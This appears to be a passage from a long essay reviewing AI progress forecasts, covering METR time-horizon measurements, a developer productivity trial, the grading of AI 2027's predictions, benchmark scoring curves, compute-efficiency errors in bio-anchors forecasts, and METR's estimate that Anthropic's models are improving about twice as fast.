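On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's long-run trend of seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much better at long tasks, but Naam's choice of the 80% line highlights that they did not become dependable on short ones.

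Part of the reason may be that success depends heavily on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If agents often fail at certain kinds of work even when the task is short, their average success rate will reach 80% only on very short tasks.

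Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, objects to the usual 50% standard for the same reason. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls it a low bar and points out that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success. Under METR's formula, if β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. The 99% horizon matters more to an employer who can't check every result.

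One reply to Naam is that METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while the OpenAI and Google tasks belong to specialists who know their own systems. Naam acknowledges that such a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, gaps of 33 and 41 times would shrink to three or four times, or about two doublings. A gap would remain, as Naam says, but a year of progress could close it.

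The benchmark side is also an extrapolation. Claude Mythos Preview has the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart. Naam puts it at four hours, and the May figure was 3 hours 6 minutes, both well short of six or nine hours. Even measured values depend on which tasks are in the set. *My picture of the present in AI*, written when the best public models had 80% horizons of a little over an hour, predicts that niche tasks unlike ordinary software engineering will increasingly dominate the 80% score. A score could then be low because the test items are odd, or high because they are tidy.

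The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If they keep the easy work for themselves, or hand over harder problems as agents improve, the rate will understate progress. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. But researchers also learn what agents are good at and may send them more of it, which would raise the rate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from such changes. Giving the March and October agents the same set of real tasks would settle this, but nobody has published such a test.

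An agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes a survey of 101 research staff in which the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep advanced coding agents for three months. But researchers also complained that agents lack judgement about research and produce sloppy work that needs close checking.

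Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, disputes forecasts that AI will do months or years of human work on its own by 2027. He still expects AI to advance incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress and that he could be doing the same.

### METR's trial with software developers

Surveys of people who like their tools are weak evidence of productivity, as a randomized trial by METR showed. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the developers listed real tasks from their own projects, mostly an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done either with any AI tools the developer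 wanted or with none. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Outside experts surveyed by METR predicted larger time savings, with economists estimating 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20% of their time.

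The most obvious objections don't explain the result. Developers often underestimate how long a task will take, and they made their estimates before they knew whether they could use AI, so that error should affect both conditions equally. If they had worked harder without AI to outdo it, the effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, and it didn't. They left only 13 tasks unfinished, split about evenly between the two conditions. Screen recordings showed that they used AI on 84% of the recorded tasks where METR allowed it, and rarely used it where METR didn't.

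How the developers used AI probably contributed to the slowdown. They said they were experimenting with AI on 119 tasks, using it as much as possible on 57, and using it normally on 70. They lost less time on the tasks where they used it normally, but still gained none. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers' results didn't improve over the study, but a few dozen hours may be too short to learn a new way of working.

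The trial covered people who knew large, mature projects very well, where a model's general knowledge adds least. It didn't measure how much AI helped beginners or people starting new programs. The models it tested are also now well over a year old.

METR reached a different conclusion about newer models in its 2026 follow-up. It wrote in its progress report for December to February that its new data suggest these models speed developers up materially, but it couldn't say by how much because its method no longer worked. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because the trial might have made them do that work by hand. The remaining tasks were therefore the ones where AI helped least, so the true gain was probably larger than the raw data showed. Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, so the time they spent on any one task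 was a poor measure of their total output.

The 19% slowdown is therefore an outdated measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is still relevant, because much of the evidence for large gains comes from asking people. It is a reason to discount the answers of OpenAI's staff, though they were judging much stronger tools.

### Predictions that came late

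Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, graded its dated predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

Each numerical prediction gets a multiplier, the actual speed of progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and the scenario had valuations of $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that figure in October, so a step predicted to take two months took about six, which gives a multiplier of roughly a third.

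The result depends on how one averages the predictions. Grouping them by category gives 58–66%. Counting each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider these figures a worse guide.

The individual results vary widely. The scenario predicted that the top score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as the forecasting model behind the scenario predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the writers' published curve, because that curve contained an error. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as the arrival of AI agents that impressed people but proved unreliable, were on schedule.

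AI 2027 has AI fully automating coding at the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, by the end of that year. Those events were 21 and 33 months away when the scenario was published. At 65% of the scenario's pace, they would take about 32 and 51 months, and so happen in late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and with that adjustment they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

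Later data have narrowed the gap. In July 2026 a preliminary update raised the estimated pace to about 75%, which on the same simple arithmetic would give dates of August 2027 and the end of 2028. The project has since put the pace at 70–90%, in line with Kokotajlo's return to a 2027 forecast. The February grading found AI's contribution to AI research behind schedule, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's later findings at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario.

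The writers graded their own predictions, although they published each one and its result in a spreadsheet. AI 2027 was also among the fastest detailed forecasts published, and three-quarters of its pace is still much faster than most surveyed experts expected.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also thought that 2025 might bring a jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that models could plausibly have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025 if developers had succeeded in greatly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, which he called somewhat but not much faster. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so models probably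 reached eight hours about six months later than he had considered possible. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cautions that the estimate was too noisy to show whether the apparent acceleration was real.

Company leaders have also missed dates. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 14 months later, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its own software. Even at a company that builds coding agents, the share was below what he had predicted for September 2025. He was much closer on the direction of change than on its timing, since Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

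OpenAI did declare one target met on time. It had promised an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that its systems could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both set the target and judged the result. A month later its agents, working alone, were still failing at about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These results are compatible only because being able to do a task doesn't mean usually succeeding at it, and because the definition of the target allows for human direction.

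### Adoption, jobs and output

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become very capable, but expect its effects to spread over decades. Someone must turn a new model into a useful product, people must learn to use it, and organisations must change their routines, rules and staffing. On this view, these steps don't speed up just because models' test scores rise faster. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to benefit factories much because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

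Narayanan restated the case in a 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He calls the framework correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement. Even then, he argues, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different.

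Unreliable models slow adoption further. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* describes a software engineer who asked several leading chatbots whether to walk or drive to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. They told him to walk. A few months earlier, similar systems had solved five of the six problems at the Mathematical Olympiad. A manager can't safely infer from the Olympiad result that a model won't make simple mistakes, so someone has to keep checking its work.

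Recent data on output fit this picture. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were rolling out AI agents at scale, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

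Evidence on jobs is more mixed. The Indian Express found only anecdotal signs that AI was destroying jobs outside the technology industry. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also find no widespread displacement, but they report that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, its effects are appearing first in hiring, and national employment totals would be slow to show them.

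Slow adoption is poor evidence that the technology is advancing slowly. Companies may take years to learn how to use existing models, and the large amount of unused capability could change work quickly once they do. Revenue figures also show that customers are paying for AI sooner than forecasters expected. Marcus warns against extrapolating that growth far ahead, and calls a forecast of $2 trillion in revenue for Anthropic in 2030 a "trillion pound baby fallacy", after the mistake of assuming that a baby who has doubled in weight will keep doubling.

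The normal-technology argument is weakest inside the AI companies, which readily adopt their own tools and can use a new model before anyone outside has seen it. If AI greatly speeds up research there, capability could keep accelerating even while most offices change slowly. Naam's reading of the internal data matters because it concerns the one workplace where slow adoption is not an explanation.

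### AGI dates that stayed late

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel still gave distant dates for AGI, even though AI had passed several of its earlier forecasts. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Without that assumption, the forecasts are later still. An 80% chance of AGI this century, with half of that probability before 2050, implies only about a 40% chance by then. But the definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where AI fell short would delay the date, even if AI had already taken over most office work.

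Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. In late July 2026 their median date was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. To meet the harder definition, a system must assemble a model car as well as pass tests of knowledge, programming and conversation, so slow progress in robotics alone could delay the first such system.

The Metaculus forecast for general AI has moved earlier and then later again. Todd wrote in 2025 that the median had been about 50 years away in 2020, and that by December 2024 it was 2031. By July 2026 the median was more than a year later than it had been in December 2024, although models had improved on almost every test in between. The forecasters may have decided that those tests are weak evidence of general ability, or the group answering the question may have changed.

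The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its own panel is substantially underestimating progress. A forecaster can accept that and still forecast a late date for AGI if they think the remaining obstacles lie in reliability, judgement and physical work, which most of those benchmarks hardly test.

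## Why the forecasts missed

The forecasts that were too low missed for different reasons. Some forecasters extended an old growth rate after progress had sped up. Others misjudged how test scores rise, or how quickly developers were learning to train models with less computation. Ambiguous wording and out-of-date starting figures in surveys caused further errors.

### An outdated growth rate

In February 2025 the best model on METR's chart was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% time horizon of about 60 minutes. If the horizon doubled every seven months, METR's long-run rate, it would reach about 3.3 hours a year later. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, about 3.6 times the slower forecast and 1.5 times the faster one.

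There was already some evidence for a faster rate. METR's original report had suggested that horizons might have doubled every three to five months since 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that only six data points supported this. Todd couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends. In this example, a halfway forecast would be about 5 hours, less than half the actual figure.

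METR changed its method between the two measurements, which complicates the comparison. In January 2026 it adopted a larger task set, which lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so growth looked steeper. In March it corrected a curve-fitting error, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The 12-hour figure already includes this correction.

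On the original tasks alone, METR estimated a time horizon of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months later. Doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon to 137 minutes over that period, and doubling every four months would have raised it to 266. The new tasks therefore didn't create the speed-up, although the interval for Opus 4.5, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, was wide enough to include both figures.

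The figure for Opus 4.6 may also be too high. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the model's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably inflate the figure too, because the tasks that appear longest are often the ones METR has overestimated. A rough correction for both problems gives 5 hours 20 minutes, which is below the four-month forecast but still well above the seven-month one.

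Revenue forecasts went wrong in a similar way. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased, even without either company growing faster. Even *AI 2027*, which overestimated the pace of progress on most measures, forecast revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

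An outdated growth rate can't explain the earliest misses. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 on its own index and October 2024 on METR's measure, but AI had beaten the Hypermind forecasts on MATH by June 2022.

### The dispute over the trend after 2024

To test whether progress had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the data and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of its four measures, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, built from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in training. The measure also has only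 about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data could show growth about to level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that its steepest point was in June 2025. Such a curve is at half its final height at that point, and the best horizons around that date were 94 to 109 minutes on METR's original tasks, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling on the same tasks, and Opus 4.6 went much further.

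Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to rule out. In it, gains from larger models slowed in late 2024, and gains from training models to reason would slow from mid-2026. It matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. In METR's longer tests of November 2026, some abilities were still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a general plateau. Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they also considered plausible. METR avoids fitting S-curves because the early part of one looks exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

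Other critics doubt that the measurements are good enough to settle the question. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models' horizons were for much of 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts the trend over several years but considers the intervals too wide to show changes over shorter periods. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors agrees that many readers overstate the precision of the estimates.

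Nguyen and Fithian found a range in METR's data where 30-minute tasks were hardly harder for AI than two-minute ones. This would have made progress look faster than it was while models were passing through that range, mostly before 2025. But growth stayed fast after the leading models had left it, so this doesn't explain the speed-up.

Whether progress sped up again in 2026 is less clear. At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.6 was slightly above the post-2024 trend, but at 80% it was on the trend or just below. Todd expected Claude Mythos Preview to reach about six hours at 80%, which would have been six months of progress in two months, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. He had also warned that Mythos might be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run, and thought these explanations more likely than AI already speeding up Anthropic's research.

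### Scores that rise along an S-curve

When a benchmark is new, models fail almost every problem and scores rise slowly. Scores rise fastest around the middle of the scale, then slow again when only the hardest problems remain. A forecaster who extends the early gains in a straight line, rather than an S-curve, will usually predict scores that are too low.

Log-odds turn the S-curve into a straight line. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 50% has odds of 1 and a score of 80% has odds of 4. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For a score p:

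L = ln(p / (1 − p))

If a score follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, L rises by the same amount each month. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026. The table extends both kinds of line to September.

| Step | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5% | ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 |
| May 2026, ten months later | 48% | ln(0.48/0.52) = −0.08 |
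| Rise per month | 4.3 points | 0.286 |
| September 2026, four months later | 48 + 17.2 | −0.08 + 1.15 = 1.07 |
| Forecast score | 65% | 1/(1 + e^−1.07) = 74% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, 32 points above the straight-line forecast. The logistic curve came nine points closer, but it wouldn't have reached 97.6% until about June 2027.

A change to the test may explain much of the rest. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. If a problem's official answer was wrong, a model that solved it correctly got no credit. In the most extreme case, 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had wrong answers, and a perfect model would have scored 58%. A score of 48% would then have meant solving 83% of the sound problems, and the logistic forecast for September would have been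 about 96%. The real effect was probably smaller, since some errors don't stop a correct answer from getting credit, and the error rate in Tier 4 may have differed from 42%.

Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, those steps are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Doublings are roughly equal steps only at low percentages. From 50%, a step of similar size reaches about 67%.

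Reading the curve as a straight line can also make forecasts too high near the top. *AI 2027* and the AI Digest respondents both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Along the curve, the rise from 72% to 85% that *AI 2027* predicted was as large a step as a rise from 50% to 69%.

The S-shape of the curve doesn't explain why forecasters missed the first MATH result. Hypermind's forecasters expected the score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, an increase of 0.67 in log-odds. It rose to 50.3%, an increase of 2.61. Even a forecaster who assumed an S-curve would have needed a rate almost four times as fast as the forecast implied to predict that score.

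### Training became cheaper faster than expected

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI system. It then forecast when developers would have that much. Her central estimate was the 2050s, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces the error mainly to algorithmic progress. The forecast depends on effective compute, the amount of computation used in training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The amount of computation depends on spending, computation per dollar and the length of training. Cotra, and the researcher Tom Davidson in a 2023 model that built on hers, were close on spending and computation per dollar but ignored changes in the length of training. They expected algorithms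 to become 30% more efficient each year, whereas the later estimate was 200%, or a tripling.

In total, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The error on algorithms accounts for a factor of 2.3 in that threefold gap. Alexander says the forecast had to cross twelve orders of magnitude. That would take about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year, but only about 12 at 10.7-fold.

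Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match an early system called AlexNet halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on a fixed, narrow test would be faster than progress towards a system that could transform the economy. Later research suggested the opposite, because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on the older task. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months. Even without her adjustment, the 16-month figure would have given only about 1.7-fold progress a year.

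She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Alexander cites Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who thought the model overconfident because it used single values for important rates instead of ranges.

The corrected model also depends partly on inputs that were not measured. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with updated growth figures. That calculation comes from *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), which reports that the new growth figures alone moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, an estimate he says is hard to ground in data.

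Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say how wrong Cotra's date was. Alexander compares it with newer forecasts. The error on algorithmic progress is better established, though estimates still vary. The post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a far higher figure, but a commenter objects that the result depends on a few models whose training was unusually wasteful.

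Faster gains in efficiency would have raised scores on many tests at once, so they may also explain some of the early benchmark misses. This is hard to check because most survey respondents never said what rate of efficiency gains they assumed.

### Questions, delays and caution

A small change in wording can move a forecast by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the second date should not be later. Respondents probably pictured a test when they read "task" and a whole workplace when they read "occupation".

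This effect may explain some of the late dates on the LEAP panel, whose definition of AGI covers occupations. It doesn't explain the low forecasts for FrontierMath or MATH, where the question was about a specific test and date. Other forecasts missed because of the figure they started from, such as the out-of-date revenue number in the AI Digest survey and the share of working hours that economists later revised.

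A delay in publication can make an old forecast look like current opinion. AI Impacts questioned researchers about unsolved mathematical problems in December 2024, three months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The report file Todd links to is from September 2026, the month OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Many respondents may have changed their minds in those 21 months. But the delay doesn't excuse the forecast, because respondents chose a date about 30 years away.

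Superforecasters' caution probably explains why they did worse than experts on AI in 2022. In geopolitics, assuming that most things will stay as they are usually works well. For a quantity that doubles every four months, the same assumption is wrong by a factor of eight after a year. A better starting point is to assume that the growth rate will stay the same.

The superforecasters' predictions for green technology fit this explanation. They were too optimistic, but less so than the experts' predictions. The same caution that made the superforecasters more accurate on green technology would have made them less accurate on AI. Caution can't fully explain the miss, though, because the experts' AI forecasts were also too low.

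### Too low on tests, too high on real work

Forecasters who assume that AI improves at tests and real work together can misjudge the timing of both. If they think AI must become a capable researcher before it can solve very hard exam problems, they will expect high scores later than they come. When AI achieves those scores, they may conclude that it is also a capable researcher and expect changes at work too soon.

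A model can do well on tests but poorly at work because a job usually links many steps. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task only about 35% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Someone who sees a score of 90% on a test of single steps could easily expect too much of the model at work. The scoring method also matters. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

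This can happen within one forecast, as it did in Crox's. His compute model used up-to-date growth rates, and his central scenario for the end of 2026 included strong scientific reasoning. It also included mass layoffs in some industries that employers would attribute directly to AI, though he added that public and regulatory backlash might slow them. By August 2026, researchers had found a gap in young people's employment but no widespread displacement.

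The pattern has exceptions. Most forecasts of revenue, which is a real-world effect, were too low. Todd expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far he has been right. But AI's discoveries in mathematics seem to lag less far behind its test scores than he expected.

### Whether forecasters corrected themselves

Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected his mistakes about the growth rate and the curve, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. His spring 2026 estimate for Mythos was about one doubling too high at the 80% level. One result isn't enough to conclude that he overcorrected, but his errors were no longer all in the same direction.

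The LEAP panel had adjusted less. In spring 2026, its experts' forecast for the 80% horizon implied a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original long-run rate. But METR had already reported in January that 50% horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Some respondents may have expected the trend to slow, or doubted that METR could measure much longer horizons. Cotra's January 2026 forecast implied a doubling roughly every five months, and it also looked too slow within weeks.

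## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

Most of the forecasts that proved too low extended a past growth rate. If AI systems now do a useful share of the research that leads to better AI systems, the growth rate itself can rise, and even a forecast that extends the latest trend could be too low. In November 2026 METR published an outside estimate of this effect at Anthropic. It judged that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. Within days some forecasters moved their dates for fully automated AI research a year or more earlier, although Anthropic had withheld most of the key evidence.

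### The feedback loop

Developers improve models by having ideas, writing code to test them, running experiments on expensive chips and building whatever works into the next large training run. An AI system that can do some of these steps helps its makers finish the next model sooner. If that model is better at research, it helps more with the one after it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" for the point at which agents can build and train models themselves, so that Claude could continuously improve later versions of Claude. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop stronger successors, which then do the same, with little or no human work.

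AI can speed up AI research long before it fully automates it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation of that research. Some observers see such use as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Two opposing forces determine whether the loop then speeds up or fades. Forethought, a research organisation, examines them with a simple economic model. Better AI adds research effort, but improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose AI systems do all the research using a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of their ability doubles the research they complete in a month. Suppose also that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each new doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the last, the next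 two take about 8.5 months and 6 months. If each takes four times as much, the next two take 24 months and 48 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. AI can therefore double the pace of progress once without starting a runaway process.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Similarly, if a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster, her total output rises only 1.8-fold, because the other half takes as long as before. Kwa (2026), of METR, applied standard economic models to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his METR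 colleagues disagree.

Experiments also need chips, and progress comes partly from larger training runs, which don't grow just because researchers write less code themselves. Suppose that half of progress comes from larger training runs and half from better algorithms, and that the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour. If training runs kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, which would take nine times the labour. Raising the overall pace to 1.7 times its old level would take almost six times the labour. These shares are only illustrative, but they show why a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

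Claims about productivity need a precise definition. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt proposes one for the fourfold gain that Anthropic had reported. The company would have to be indifferent between keeping its current AI tools and giving up all AI in exchange for technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were worth that much, and said he would radically shorten his timelines if they were.

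### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, headcount, staff surveys and records of AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which developers charge for use of a model), which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

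The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

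Much of the recent data comes from models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. METR dated each model by when most employees could use it, which put unreleased and released models on one timeline. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible.

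The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index built from many benchmarks also needs an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, because the scores alone do not determine how large a step on the index is. When METR varied this and other choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

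When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first explanation would bring the true figure closer to 1.4. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration.

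METR based its overall judgement of "around twice" on more than these scores. The team had expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration unlikely, but most people on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal data. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, which is the simplest alternative explanation to better research. But Anthropic could also have hired more people, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor.

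So far, AI has contributed mainly by helping people. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". It found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR had changed its view of these limits several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its latest view.

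### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In October, those using the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, about double the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

These numbers came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service, where people voted with emoji reactions. METR treated them as very loose evidence. Staff who like a tool may be more eager to vote, and few people can accurately imagine how they would do today's work without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

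AI also changes which tasks people do. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. If AI does ten such experiments in a day, the researcher may reasonably feel ten times faster. But people used to skip those experiments partly because they expected less from them, so the ten results together are probably worth less than ten times a day's work before AI.

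A broader survey shows the same gap between speed and value. METR (2026) asked users of AI tools how much the tools had improved their work, and the median estimates were that it was three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Respondents estimated that the tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR doubted that even the gains in value were as large as reported.

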